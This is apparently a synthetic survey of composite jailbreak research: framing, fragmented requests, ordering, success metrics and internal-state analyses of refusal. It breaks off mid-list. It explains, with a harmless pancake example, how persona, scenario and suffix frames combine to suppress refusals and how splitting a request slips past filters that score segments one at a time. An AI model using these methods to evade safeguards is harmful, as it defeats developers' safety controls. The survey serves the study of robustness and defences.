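# Composite and Ordering-Based Jailbreak Prompts: Framing, Fragments, Order and Automated Search

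## Composite prompts, refusals and how attack success is measured

A large language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. The text a user sends is called the prompt. Companies that offer these models train them to decline certain requests, such as help with a crime, and often add filters. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content that the training or filters should have prevented. The part of the input that states or implies the forbidden thing is the core request. A composite jailbreak prompt changes the text around the core request, how the request is split into parts, or where it appears, and can leave its wording unchanged.

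Users have shared jailbreaks on social media since ChatGPT was first released, and some of the early ones were elaborate role-play scripts containing an ordinary forbidden question. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) was the first systematic attempt to explain jailbreaks, and much of the later vocabulary comes from it.

### How a model comes to refuse

In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, and in doing so learns languages, facts and file formats, among other things. Further training teaches it to follow instructions, and safety training teaches it to refuse some of them. In safety training, people or another AI system give feedback on the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers they prefer. A refusal is therefore a learned tendency rather than an explicit rule, and one has to test how far it extends beyond the training examples.

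Filters are programs separate from the model. An input filter checks the prompt before it reaches the model and can block it, while an output filter checks the answer before it reaches the user. *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), calls them pre-filters and post-filters. Either kind can be a small classifier or a set of handwritten rules. Some newer filters, called exchange classifiers, judge the answer together with the prompt that produced it.

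Current products show this separation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two configurations, with extra safeguards on the general-use version that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a combination of trained refusals, system-level classifiers and offline abuse detection. By contrast, people who run an open-weight model on their own machine get no moderation unless they add it. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) uses this setting as its test bed.

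A reported jailbreak means little unless the reader knows which safeguards were active. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that its jailbreak tests attack the main model directly, without the production safeguards, and therefore measure only one of several layers of protection.

### A prompt as a list of segments

Most definitions of a jailbreak compare two prompts. Wei and colleagues start with a prompt P that asks for something the model should refuse, and define an attack as any modified prompt P′ meant to get an on-topic answer to P. Their attacker can only type into the chat window, not change the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) or the message history. Xu and colleagues describe the modified prompt as the output of a transformation T, a rule meant to rewrite the harmful prompt while keeping its intent.

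That notation hides what T actually does, and for composite prompts this is the interesting part. It helps to write a prompt as an ordered list of segments,

P = (s₁, s₂, …, sₙ),

where each segment is a contiguous stretch of text with its own function: some background, a task, an instruction about the format of the answer. Three different things can then change.

- The wording of a segment: sᵢ becomes sᵢ′, with synonyms, misspellings or another language, and everything else stays put.
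- The set of segments: someone adds a background story, removes an instruction, or splits one segment into several.
- The order: the same segments, word for word, stand in a different sequence.

A prompt's arrangement is the set and order of its segments, together with any nesting of one segment inside another. A model has lexical robustness if it keeps refusing when the wording or characters of a request change but the arrangement does not. It has structural robustness if it keeps refusing when the arrangement changes but the core request keeps its meaning. Answering a rearranged prompt is not a failure if the prompt no longer asks for the forbidden thing.

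A model might recognise a forbidden question in every spelling and paraphrase but miss it when it is split into four pieces. The reverse is also possible, at least in principle.

Papers make similar distinctions under other names, but the names are not consistent across papers. Pratap and colleagues separate token-level attacks from semantic ones (a token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which a model reads). They call a prompt semantic if it reads as ordinary fluent language and contains no compact run of tokens whose removal would make the attack fail. Xu and colleagues instead contrast token-level attacks with "prompt-level" ones. The two papers disagree about PAIR, a well-known method in which one language model keeps revising a prompt to get past another. Pratap and colleagues group it with the token-level attacks, while Xu and colleagues group it with the prompt-level ones.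 Pratap and colleagues also use "structure-level" for one defence's reformatting of a prompt, which is much narrower than a change of arrangement. A reader comparing results across papers has to check what the researchers changed and ignore the label.

### The pancake rule

To illustrate these distinctions with a harmless example, suppose an operator forbids its assistant to give pancake recipes but allows everything else about cooking. A user who wants a recipe anyway can ask in several ways.

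| Version | What the user sends, in outline | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | One segment asking for a pancake recipe | Nothing; this is the baseline |
| Reworded | The same single request, with a regional name for pancakes or a misspelling | Wording |
| Framed | A story about a café cook, with the request for the recipe inside it | Set of segments (one added) and nesting |
| Fragmented | Separate questions about the batter, the pan and the timing, each innocent alone | Set of segments (one split into several) |
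| Reordered | Background about a brunch, the request, and a note on layout, with the request moved from first place to last | Order |

A frame is a role, story or stated purpose placed around the core request, such as the story in the framed version. Fragments are segments that each carry only part of the core request and look harmless alone, such as the separate questions in the fragmented version.

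In this example, the reordered version should be compared with the same three segments in their original order. Comparing it with the plain request, which has only one segment, would mix the effect of the order with the effect of the extra material. Framing and splitting also usually change the wording, because putting a request inside a story alters its grammar and splitting it requires new words in each part. Researchers who report that "framing works" may therefore be partly measuring a change of wording, unless they kept the wording of the core request fixed.

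### Counting successes

Say a tester sends the pancake assistant 100 prompts. It openly refuses 40 and gives some other reply to the remaining 60. Of those replies, 35 contain a recipe that a cook could follow. The other 25 go off topic, describe the history of pancakes, or say a recipe will follow but don't include one.

The non-refusal rate, here 60%, is the share of attempts that the model does not openly refuse, regardless of the answer's quality. The attack success rate, here 35%, is the share of attempts that yield an answer judged both harmful and responsive to the request. The gap of 25 percentage points consists of replies that did not openly refuse but were not judged both harmful and responsive.

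In practice, the gap between two measures of success can be far wider. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight attacks on three small open-weight models with 50 requests each. For the attack that translates requests into languages with little training data, a search for refusal phrases found none in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%), but a model that scored the answers for usefulness passed only 4 (2.7%). The researchers also read the 50 final replies from one of the three models and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

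Wei and colleagues had handled the same problem three years earlier by using three labels instead of two: refusal, on-topic answer and unclear. When they sent encoded requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, 6% of the outcomes were refusals, 3% were on-topic answers and 91% were unclear, mostly because the model could not read the encoding. Counting every outcome except a refusal as a success would have given the attack a 94% success rate.

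The judge decides whether an answer counts as a success. It can be a person (Wei and colleagues labelled several thousand outputs by hand), a list of phrases, or another language model. Judges make mistakes, and *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out that false positives raise the attack success rate. Xu and colleagues specify that the judge should see the answer alongside the original request, never the rewritten one, because the rewriting may have made the intent hard to recognise. This is essential for the fragmented pancake prompt, where the answers look fine as replies to separate questions about batter and pans but may together fulfil the original request, "give me a pancake recipe".

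A widely used scoring rule comes from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. The judge notes whether the model refused (r is 1 for a refusal, 0 otherwise) and rates the answer from 1 to 5 for how specific it is (s) and how convincing (c). After rescaling to the range from 0 to 1, the score is

(1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8.

A refusal scores 0, and so does a non-refusal with no content, because it gets the lowest mark on both ratings. A recipe with quantities but muddled steps might get s = 4 and c = 3, which gives 0.625, and Nguyen and colleagues would count it as a success because their threshold is 0.5. The hand labels in *Jailbroken* count any on-topic answer as a success, regardless of quality. The two papers' success rates therefore measure different things, even though both exclude empty non-refusals.

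The denominator also varies. The pancake count used attempts, but many benchmarks use goals, meaning distinct requests, and score a goal as broken if any one of several attempts at it succeeds. Suppose the 100 pancake prompts were five tries at each of 20 questions. The 35 usable answers could come from as few as 7 questions or from all 20, so the same answers could give a success rate per goal anywhere from 35% to 100%.

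More tries also raise the measured success rate without any improvement in the attack. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of p = 1%, where 90 attempts succeed at least once about 60% of the time. They then asked Llama 2, an open-weight model from 2023, the same 50 harmful requests 100 times each, in their original wording and with the ordinary amount of randomness in its replies. Their usefulness judge had found no successes with one try per request, but with 100 tries it found at least one for half of the requests. That 50% is probably too high, because some of the replies were incoherent and choosing the best of 100 makes it more likely that a judging error counts as a success. Still, any study of rearranged prompts has to try the plain request the same number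 of times, or it will attribute successes to the arrangement that came from repetition.

In OpenAI's multi-turn tests, when an attacker gets n attempts, the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n. This standard is strict and sensible, since a real attacker can try again.

Attackers also want jailbreaks they can reuse. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that works on most target questions in a domain, so an attacker doesn't need a new one for each question. In the pancake case, it would be one café story that yields recipes for crêpes, blini and drop scones. Wei and colleagues noted early on that attackers can build jailbreaks without reference to the particular request, unlike many of the adversarial inputs studied in earlier machine-learning research. An average success rate can hide whether the successes came from one such strategy or from separate attempts that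 happened to work.

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on all these measures. Testers therefore also need harmless requests to measure the false refusal rate, which is the share of legitimate requests that the model refuses. In *Jailbroken*, Anthropic's Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack but also refused a harmless control question in the same role-play wrapping. It may have learned to reject the frame, and this evidence does not show whether it recognised the request inside. For this reason, *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) argues for restoring harmless requests to tests of encoded prompts, and OpenAI now plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones.

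### Two early explanations

Wei and colleagues proposed two hypotheses for why changing the text around a request can affect a model's response, even when the model can understand the request either way.

They called the first "competing objectives". Training rewards a model for continuing text plausibly, following instructions and staying safe, and a prompt can set these goals against each other. One of their attacks told the model to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase. Models normally follow harmless-looking instructions, and in ordinary text a reply that begins agreeably rarely turns into a refusal. GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to 22% of 32 harmful requests under this attack, compared with 3% when the researchers sent the requests plainly. When they replaced the phrase with a neutral greeting as a control, the figure fell to 6%. The attack and the control differ by only five requests,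 seven against two, and Claude v1.3 answered none in either case, so the evidence is thin. A second comparison gave clearer results. GPT-4 answered 25% of the requests and Claude 16% when the instructions ruled out the usual language of refusal, and neither model answered any when those instructions were reversed.

The second explanation, mismatched generalization, is that pretraining draws on a larger and more varied body of text than safety training, so the model can handle kinds of input that safety training did not cover. Encoded requests were the clearest example. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not follow them, but the more capable GPT-4 could, and it answered 34% of the harmful ones. Wei and colleagues concluded that scale alone would not close this gap, and that a filter weaker than the model it guards will miss whatever only the model can read.

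An encoding changes the characters of a request, so it tests lexical robustness. The same paper lists other inputs outside the range of safety training, some of which change the arrangement instead, such as splitting sensitive words into pieces or writing many unrelated requests in a row. The unrelated requests alone had a success rate of 44% against GPT-4 and 47% against Claude v1.3. Claude's result is more informative because there was evidence that Anthropic had trained that model specifically to refuse harmful role play. That training worked against role play but did not carry over to a different arrangement. This is the origin of the idea that safety training covers fewer kinds of input than general training does.

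Wei and colleagues could not inspect the training of the commercial models they tested, and called their confirmation of the two explanations indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the explanations as a prominent hypothesis and the causes as insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) restates the coverage argument in terms of overfitting, with safety training tied too closely to the patterns it contained. The two explanations are hard to distinguish in practice. If a café story gets a pancake recipe out of the assistant, the goal of helping with fiction may have outweighed the rule, or safety training may have included no examples of a recipe hidden in a story.

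The models in *Jailbroken* are long out of date, and developers have since worked on the coverage problem directly by using automated attackers to generate training data. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of this gap may arise because the fixed jailbreak sets in OpenAI's system card consist of prompts that attackers wrote to defeat earlier models, which are therefore likely to do badly on them. The better evidence on generalization is that half the prompts in those sets came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training, and Astra's refusal rates on the sets were still high. OpenAI does not say how many of the prompts changed the wording of a request and how many changed its arrangement.

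## Benign framing around a harmful request

Honest users often frame their requests with context. A locksmith who asks how to open a certain lock will probably mention the job, and an assistant that ignored this would be a worse assistant. It is therefore not a fault in itself for a model to change its answer when the context changes. But the model usually cannot check the context, and a false explanation can be worded exactly like a true one.

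*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) reports a small test of how such context affects a model's refusals. The test used 24 dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and wrote each in three versions. One request, for example, is about how to get into a locked phone. In the benign version, the user has forgotten the passcode to their own phone. In the harmful version, the phone belongs to a former partner whose messages the user wants to read. The third version gives no context. Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open-weight model with 1.5 billion parameters, refused 33% of the requests with benign context, 62% with no context and 71% with harmful context.

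The model refused 8 of the 24 requests with benign context, 15 with no context and 17 with harmful context. If the seven-request gap between benign context and no context came from seven requests changing in the same direction and no others changing, chance alone would produce a split this lopsided about once in 64 tries, so the benign context probably had an effect. The two-request gap between no context and harmful context could easily be noise. The model also did badly with both kinds of context, refusing 8 requests that came with an innocent explanation and failing to refuse 7 that came with a harmful one. The figures come from a search for refusal phrases, which can't establish whether those 7 replies were useful to the person asking.

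Kwon calls the test exploratory. It shows that one small model adjusts somewhat, but crudely, to a stated purpose. It cannot show how much an attacker gains by stating a false purpose, because testing that requires requests a model should refuse in every context. Requests for a pancake recipe are an example. The pancake rule has no exception for cafés, so a café story gives the assistant no reason to provide one. Training a model to refuse such requests however they are framed makes sense, but training it to refuse the phone question in the same way would do harm.

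### Taking a roleplay frame apart

In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) took harmful requests from two public test collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, and wrote a benign counterpart for each with the same topic, grammar and output format. They then placed both versions inside academic, military, security-exercise and historical frames, without hiding or rewording the requests. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B, which have between 7 and 14 billion parameters.

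The frames removed most refusals. Depending on the model and the collection, the models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the plain harmful requests, and between 0% and 10.4% of the framed ones, averaged over the four frames. For every model except Gemma, the comparison is confounded because the plain prompts came with a one-line system message that the framed prompts lacked. Gemma's refusals still fell, from 52.7% to 4.2% on AdvBench. Its false refusals also fell, from 18.1% of the benign counterparts to under 1% with every frame, so the frames made Gemma less likely to refuse in general.

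The more informative experiment kept the system message constant and split each frame into three segments. The persona, which comes before the request, gives the model a role and an assignment. The scenario introduces the request as part of a story. The suffix, which follows the request, contains the task, the rules and the instructions for the output. Each segment can be present or absent, which gives 2³ = 8 prompts per request, with the remaining segments always in the same words and order. A language model acted as judge and sorted the answers into refusals, harmful compliance (concrete help towards a harmful goal) and everything else. These are the averages for Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 over 257 AdvBench requests, 200 HarmBench requests and the four frames:

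| Segments around the request | Harmful compliance | Refusal | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% | 8.1% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% | 9.0% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% | 16.7% |
| Suffix | 26.4% | 64.6% | 9.0% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% | 25.8% |
| Persona and suffix | 50.9% | 40.3% | 8.8% |
| Scenario and suffix | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% | 15.4% |

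Each segment has little effect alone. Adding the scenario to the bare request raises harmful compliance by 5.4 percentage points, but adding it when the suffix is already there raises compliance by 39.4 points. The 34.0-point difference is the interaction, the part of the joint effect that exceeds the sum of the separate effects. With Qwen3 included, Chowdhury and colleagues put the interaction at 35.0 points, with a 95% interval of 32.9 to 37.0. Across the same four models, adding the scenario to the suffix raises harmful compliance by 38.4 points, adding the suffix to the scenario raises it by 53.7, and adding the persona to both raises it by 12.4.

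With the persona present, the interaction becomes slightly negative, at −9.2 points. A ceiling effect may explain part of this, since persona and scenario together already reach 50.5%, and persona and suffix reach about the same, which leaves less room for a further increase.

The segments also affect refusal and harmful compliance differently. The scenario alone lowers the refusal rate about as much as the suffix alone (14.0 points against 13.4), but raises harmful compliance less than half as much. Persona with scenario and scenario with suffix have almost identical refusal rates, 23.6% and 23.7%, but their harmful compliance differs by 15 points, so counting only refusals would make them look equally effective. The scenario seems to be better at preventing refusals than at eliciting harmful answers, and the instructions after the request do more to elicit them.

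These effects depend on the judge, which marked 9,302 of its 58,496 verdicts as uncertain. Chowdhury and colleagues recalculated the effects as if every uncertain verdict and every "other" answer were wrong in the least favourable direction. The scenario's effect when the suffix is present would shrink to 9.9 points, and the suffix's effect when the scenario is present would shrink to 17.9, so both would still be positive. The persona's effect and the interaction could change sign. This worst case doesn't estimate the judge's real error rate, but it shows that the two large effects are much safer to rely on than the exact way they combine.

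There are two further doubts about what a frame adds. First, the experiment compares prompts with and without each segment, but doesn't replace the segment with neutral text of the same length, so some of the effect may come from the extra length alone. Second, when Llama received 258 benign counterparts of the harmful requests inside the security-exercise frame's scenario and suffix, the judge labelled 31.4% of the answers harmful and only 14.3% useful, and found 57.4% repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant. Chowdhury and colleagues cannot tell whether the answers drifted into harmful material, whether they discussed defence in ambiguous terms, or whether the judge mislabelled them. If they did drift, some of the harm in the framed answers came from the frame rather than the core request.

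### Recognising harm and refusing

A model might answer a framed request because the frame hides the harm, or because the model recognises the harm but still does not refuse. To tell these apart, Chowdhury and colleagues examined the models' internal states, which are the lists of numbers a language model computes for each token at each layer. They took the average state for harmful requests and subtracted the average state for their benign counterparts. In this work, "recognising harm" refers only to this measurable difference and does not imply understanding.

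They measured the contrast in two places. One is the request itself. The other is the short run of formatting tokens that marks the start of the model's reply, the last thing the model reads before it produces a word. Call the contrast without a frame r and the contrast with a frame δ. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the score is

ρ = ⟨δ, r⟩ / ‖r‖².

The numerator measures how far δ points along r, and the denominator scales the result by the strength of r. A score of 1 means the harmful–benign difference is as strong along its original direction as before, and a score near 0 means almost none of it remains in that direction.

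Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 each refused some AdvBench requests when asked plainly but not when framed. For these requests, the late-layer score was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request and 0.09 to 0.14 at the start of the reply. When the models still refused the framed request, the score at the start of the reply was higher, at 0.26 to 0.30. Qwen3 is excluded because it never refused a framed request, which leaves no group to compare. HarmBench gave the same pattern with somewhat higher scores. At the request, the two groups barely differed. In Llama, the score was 0.80 for requests the model stopped refusing and 0.83 for those it still refused, and in Gemma the scores were 0.80 and 0.74.

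Chowdhury and colleagues call this pattern safety-relay attenuation. They credit Zhao and colleagues (2025) with distinguishing harmfulness at the instruction from refusal at the positions after it, and add a link between this separation and the parts of a frame. The score is the relative size of the contrast multiplied by its alignment with the old direction. For Llama on AdvBench, the contrast both shrinks and turns at the start of the reply, where its size falls to 0.287 of its former value and its alignment to 0.470, for a product of about 0.13.

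The low score at the start of the reply is partly to be expected. Without a frame, a model is about to refuse the harmful request and answer the benign one, so the contrast between them includes the difference between refusing and answering. Inside a successful frame, the model is not about to refuse either request, so that part of the contrast must shrink, and the score partly measures the behaviour it is meant to explain.

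The high score at the request is also partly due to how these models process text. The state at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. If the pancake assistant receives "give me a pancake recipe" followed by three lines about layout, its states at the words "pancake recipe" are the same as they would be without those lines. A suffix alone must therefore leave the score at the request at exactly 1. Only text placed before the request, such as a persona, can change the states there, and the full frames lowered the score to about 0.8. The start of the reply comes after the whole prompt, so the states there can draw on both the request and the layout instructions.

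Kwon found the extreme case of this with a different attack, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply. Refusals by Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 100% to 3%. A simple classifier applied to the model's states at the end of the prompt gave a harm score of 0.975 to the requests the model now answered, compared with 0.966 for plain harmful requests and 0.055 for benign ones. Kwon notes that the attack could not have changed those states, since they come before the words the attacker writes. But the high score shows that the model had not simply failed to detect the harm in the requests it answered.

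Recognizing harm still has some influence on whether the model refuses. When Kwon used a weaker opening, the model refused 41 of 70 requests, and the harm score predicted which ones moderately better than chance (0.63 to 0.72, where 0.5 is guessing). In another exploratory check, roleplay left the harm signal in place, but encodings that the model could not decode made it collapse. This fits the two explanations that Wei and colleagues proposed. An unreadable encoding prevents the model from recognizing harm, while a story seems to act later, when several goals compete to shape the reply.

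### Editing the states directly

To test whether the states cause refusals or only correlate with them, Chowdhury and colleagues kept the prompts fixed and changed the states at the start of the reply. Adding back the missing contrast restored refusal for up to 100% of framed requests, and removing the contrast from plain requests stopped up to 96.8% of refusals. Both figures are maxima, and they are exploratory because the researchers tested the edits on the same requests they derived them from. In Qwen3, the best edit for restoring the contrast changed refusal by 0.2 to 100 percentage points, depending on the frame.

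In a stricter test, the researchers derived the edits from one set of AdvBench requests and applied them to another, using two of the four frames. To undo the scenario, for instance, they shifted the states towards their average in prompts without the scenario. No prompt in this test included the persona.

| Model | Harmful compliance after undoing the scenario | Harmful compliance after undoing the suffix |
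|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −54.5 points | −29.4 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | −71.7 points | −33.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −36.5 points | −10.9 points |
| Qwen3-14B | −13.2 points | −35.0 points |

With the persona present, the effects were less consistent, and in Qwen3 they were close to zero. Earlier analyses in the same project had already used 230 of the test set's 258 requests, so the results show that the effects persist on a second set, which is weaker evidence than an independent confirmation.

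The edits that undid the scenario also raised refusals of the benign counterparts, by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. An edit that makes a model refuse nearly everything shows that those states influence refusal, but it is useless as a safeguard.

In Llama, the researchers narrowed the effect down to smaller parts of the model. They replaced the output of three attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, with the same heads' output from a prompt without the scenario. This cut harmful compliance by 56.2 points, and two randomly chosen groups of three heads did not reproduce the cut. Putting the three heads' output from a scenario prompt into a prompt without one raised harmful compliance by only 20.5 points, so these heads carry some of the scenario's effect and other parts presumably carry the rest. For the suffix, the largest cut (33.3 points) came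 from one of the blocks that process each position separately.

It is still unclear what the heads do. Chowdhury and colleagues guessed that they respond to the difference between carrying out an activity and analysing it. Swapping the heads' outputs between prompts to carry out an activity and prompts to analyse it had a large effect, but swaps between two wordings of the analysis instruction also shifted harmful compliance, by −12.5 points in one case and +25.0 in another. The guess may be partly right, but the heads are clearly sensitive to wording as well.

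### Refusal-escape directions

In *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, Chen, Liu and Cao (2026) start from theory, representing a prompt as a matrix X with one row of numbers per token and a jailbreak as a path from the plain harmful prompt to the altered one. U(X) is the set of directions in which small changes to X alter the model's interpretation of the harm in the request. Y is a direction in the model's last layer that tracks answering as opposed to refusing. The change in X that would raise this answering signal fastest is J(X)\*Y, where J(X) contains the rates at which the last layer responds to each input number and the star denotes the reverse mapping, from the last layer back to the input.

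The refusal-escape direction is whatever is left of J(X)\*Y after removing everything that lies in U(X):

R(X) = P(J(X)\*Y),

where P projects onto the directions perpendicular to U(X). For small changes that leave the interpretation of harm alone, only the component along R(X) can move the model towards an answer.

In a toy example, one number measures how plainly a prompt asks for pancakes, and a second measures how much café story surrounds the question. Suppose the answering signal falls by 3 for each unit of the first number and rises by 4 for each unit of the second, so it rises fastest in the direction (−3, 4). If the assistant's interpretation of the request depends only on the first number, removing that part leaves (0, 4). Adding story then moves the assistant towards giving a recipe while it still recognises a request for pancakes. If the second number had no effect on the signal,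 the remainder would be (0, 0) and there would be no escape direction.

Chen and colleagues prove that R(X) splits exactly into contributions from the network's parts. Their main emphasis is on the terminal source, the part of Y in the last layer that the harm-related directions do not cover when carried forward through the network. This part influences answering without passing through the interpretation of harm.

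Their claimed trade-off between safety and usefulness rests on a property of analytic functions, which are, roughly, functions so smooth that their behaviour in one small patch determines their behaviour everywhere in a connected region. Removing every escape direction near harmful prompts would determine exactly what certain shared parts of the network compute there. Good answers to benign prompts also constrain what those parts compute. If the two constraints correspond to different analytic functions, no parameter setting can satisfy both exactly.

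Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is conditional. They do not prove that the two demands differ in any particular model, though they think requiring them to coincide would be very restrictive. The theorem also depends on the suppression being exact. The S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is analytic and never reaches 0 or 1, but it lies below 0.00001 at x = −12 and above 0.99999 at x = 12, so the difference hardly matters in practice. A network could likewise keep its escape directions negligibly small near harmful prompts and work normally elsewhere without contradicting the theorem. Chen and colleagues accept that partial suppression may be enough and leave its trade-offs as an open question.

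Their experiments are less persuasive than the definition. They tested five open-weight models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on five published attack methods, using 100 pairs of plain and jailbroken prompts for each combination. They had no independent measure of U(X), so they used the direction in which the plain prompt most affects answering or refusing. That choice makes the escape direction zero at the plain prompt by construction. When they inserted blank placeholder tokens, a nonzero escape direction appeared. This suggests that added positions give an attacker extra leverage, which is relevant to frames, but it does not show that the plain prompt had no escape direction to begin with.

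Chen and colleagues also report that escape directions account for nearly all of the local shift from refusing to answering along the path, with a ratio close to 1. The ratio has to be 1 for a frame that keeps the request word for word, because the path changes only the added positions, and their stand-in for U(X) contains only zeros there. Their finding that the terminal source aligns most consistently with the shift is more interesting, but it lacks a comparison with failed attacks or harmless rewrites. They list both comparisons as future work, along with a test of whether suppressing escape directions reduces jailbreak success.

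### Whether the two accounts agree

Both accounts hold that refusal depends on more than recognizing harm, and that text around a request can act on those other factors. Both use Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, but neither confirms the other. Chen and colleagues assume that the interpretation of harm stays fixed along the path. Chowdhury and colleagues measured something close to that interpretation and found it mostly preserved, at 0.75 to 0.80 for the AdvBench requests that the models stopped refusing. Because Chen and colleagues derive their harm directions from refusal behaviour, their experiments cannot separate the interpretation of harm from refusal, as the theory does. The matched pairs separate them better, although nobody has independently validated the benign counterparts and at least one of them still contains a harmful request.

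The trade-off is not a point of agreement either, because none of these edits removes escape directions exactly, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. The size of the trade-off also evidently depends on the edit. Gemma's 87.4-point rise in benign refusals looks like the trade-off in the theorem, but replacing the three heads in Llama cut harmful compliance by 56.2 points and raised benign refusals by only 0.4. The Llama result makes the edit look better than it is, since so few of the benign answers were useful beforehand. In a cleaner example from Kwon, on the attack on the opening of the reply, adding back the average difference between the model's refusing and complying states restored refusal to 75% of harmful requests, while benign refusals rose from 12% to 18%.

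A direct test would use the harmful–benign contrast from matched pairs as U(X), compute the escape direction from it, and check whether a roleplay frame moves the prompt further along that direction than neutral text of the same length does. Chen and colleagues suggest such contrasts as a better basis for later work.

All the internal evidence comes from open-weight models, because the measurements require access to the models' internal states, and nearly all of it comes from small models. The dual-use test used a single model of 1.5 billion parameters, the escape directions come from models of 4 to 14 billion, and the segment-by-segment results come from models of 7 to 14 billion. The only check on a larger model applied the security-exercise frame to AdvBench requests on Llama-3.1-70B, where it raised harmful compliance from 2.5% to 34.2%. The harm contrast again persisted at the request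 and faded at the start of the reply. But the 70-billion-parameter model still refused 64.8% of the framed requests, while Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.5% with the same frame. The two refusal rates come from different scoring methods, but the gap is wide enough to be a good reason not to apply the small models' success rates to larger ones.

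## Requests split into fragments

A frame leaves the core request in one piece. However long the café story is, one sentence still contains the request for a pancake recipe, and a filter that checks every sentence can find it. If the user instead asks separately about the batter, the pan and the timing, no single sentence contains the whole request.

Splitting works because most forbidden things have ordinary parts, and a model that refused all questions about those parts would be useless for legitimate work. *LLM Censorship* (2023) made this argument early on, under the name "mosaic prompts". A user who knows the structure of the forbidden text can request each piece separately, in a permissible form, and assemble the pieces without the model. The paper concludes that checking outputs cannot prevent this unless the model's inputs are restricted so severely that it loses much of its usefulness.

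The user needs to know the structure of the task. Someone who doesn't know that batter should rest won't ask how long to rest it. Other attacks put all the fragments into one prompt and leave the model to assemble them. The model then has the whole request, as does any filter that reads the entire prompt, so failing to recognize it is harder to excuse.

### Why scoring the parts can miss the whole

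Suppose a filter gives any text x a score f(x) between 0 and 1 for how clearly it breaks the rule, and blocks whatever reaches a threshold t. If the filter scores segments one at a time and keeps the highest score, a prompt P = (s₁, …, sₙ) gets through whenever

max(f(s₁), …, f(sₙ)) < t,

even if f(P), the score for the whole prompt read together, is above t. These invented scores show the gap for the pancake rule, with a threshold of 0.5:

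| Text the filter scores | Invented score |
|---|---|
| A question about mixing a thin batter | 0.20 |
| A question about the heat of the pan | 0.10 |
| A question about when to flip | 0.30 |
| All three questions read together | 0.90 |

The highest single score is 0.30, so the prompt passes. Lowering the threshold to 0.30 would stop it, but would also block questions about when to flip an omelette. Adding the scores doesn't help either, because three questions about an omelette could have the same scores as the pancake questions, and therefore the same total of 0.60. No formula that uses only the separate scores can tell the two prompts apart, because the difference lies in what the questions mean together.

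*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves a related result for AI agents, which are models that take actions with tools. In its deliberately minimal counterexample, one agent has capability A, another has capability B, and a forbidden capability C requires both, so the agents can reach C only together. The paper concludes that validating each component separately does not guarantee that the combined system is safe. The proof does not rule out checking the combined system, and it does not show how often such combinations arise in practice.

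Some real filters use the highest-score rule. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes one that divides a long input into overlapping windows, classifies each window separately and flags the input if any window is unsafe. In the paper's example, a window is 4,096 tokens long and a new one starts every 2,048 tokens. The filter therefore classifies neighbouring fragments together, and the three pancake questions would easily fit in one window. The paper says the method catches attacks that spread a request across the input, which is plausible for fragments that are close together but much less so for distant ones. Two fragments at random positions in a text of 64,000 tokens would share a window about 9% of the time.

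Reading all the messages together is also difficult. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) separates direct harm, where a single message realises a harmful intent, from harm where the contents of several messages jointly entail that intent. The paper points out that nobody can list all harmful intents in advance, so a monitor has to recognise ones it has never been given. In one of the benchmark's harder test sets, every second request is harmless and unrelated to the others. Trying every combination is impractical, since 20 messages have more than a million subsets. A monitor that waits for the last fragment may also act too late, because an agent can infer the goal from some of the fragments and start working towards it.

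### Scattered facts in a long text

DrAttack (2024) split harmful prompts into sub-prompts along grammatical lines and led the model to reassemble them, which raised success rates on the models of its day. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) split requests by meaning to test whether a model refuses a harmful goal that it has to work out.

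They took the first 100 requests in AdvBench and presented each in four ways:

- **Direct retrieval.** The complete request stands word for word in the text. This is the control.
- **Single-hop aggregation.** Two fragments complement each other, as when one gives the ingredients of a pancake and the other the cooking method.
- **Chain reasoning.** Three fragments form a sequence, and each depends on the one before.
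- **Multi-hop deduction.** There are four fragments, and the model has to infer a link that none of them names. Two might describe a flat, round food that people eat on Shrove Tuesday, leaving the model to conclude that the other two are about pancakes.

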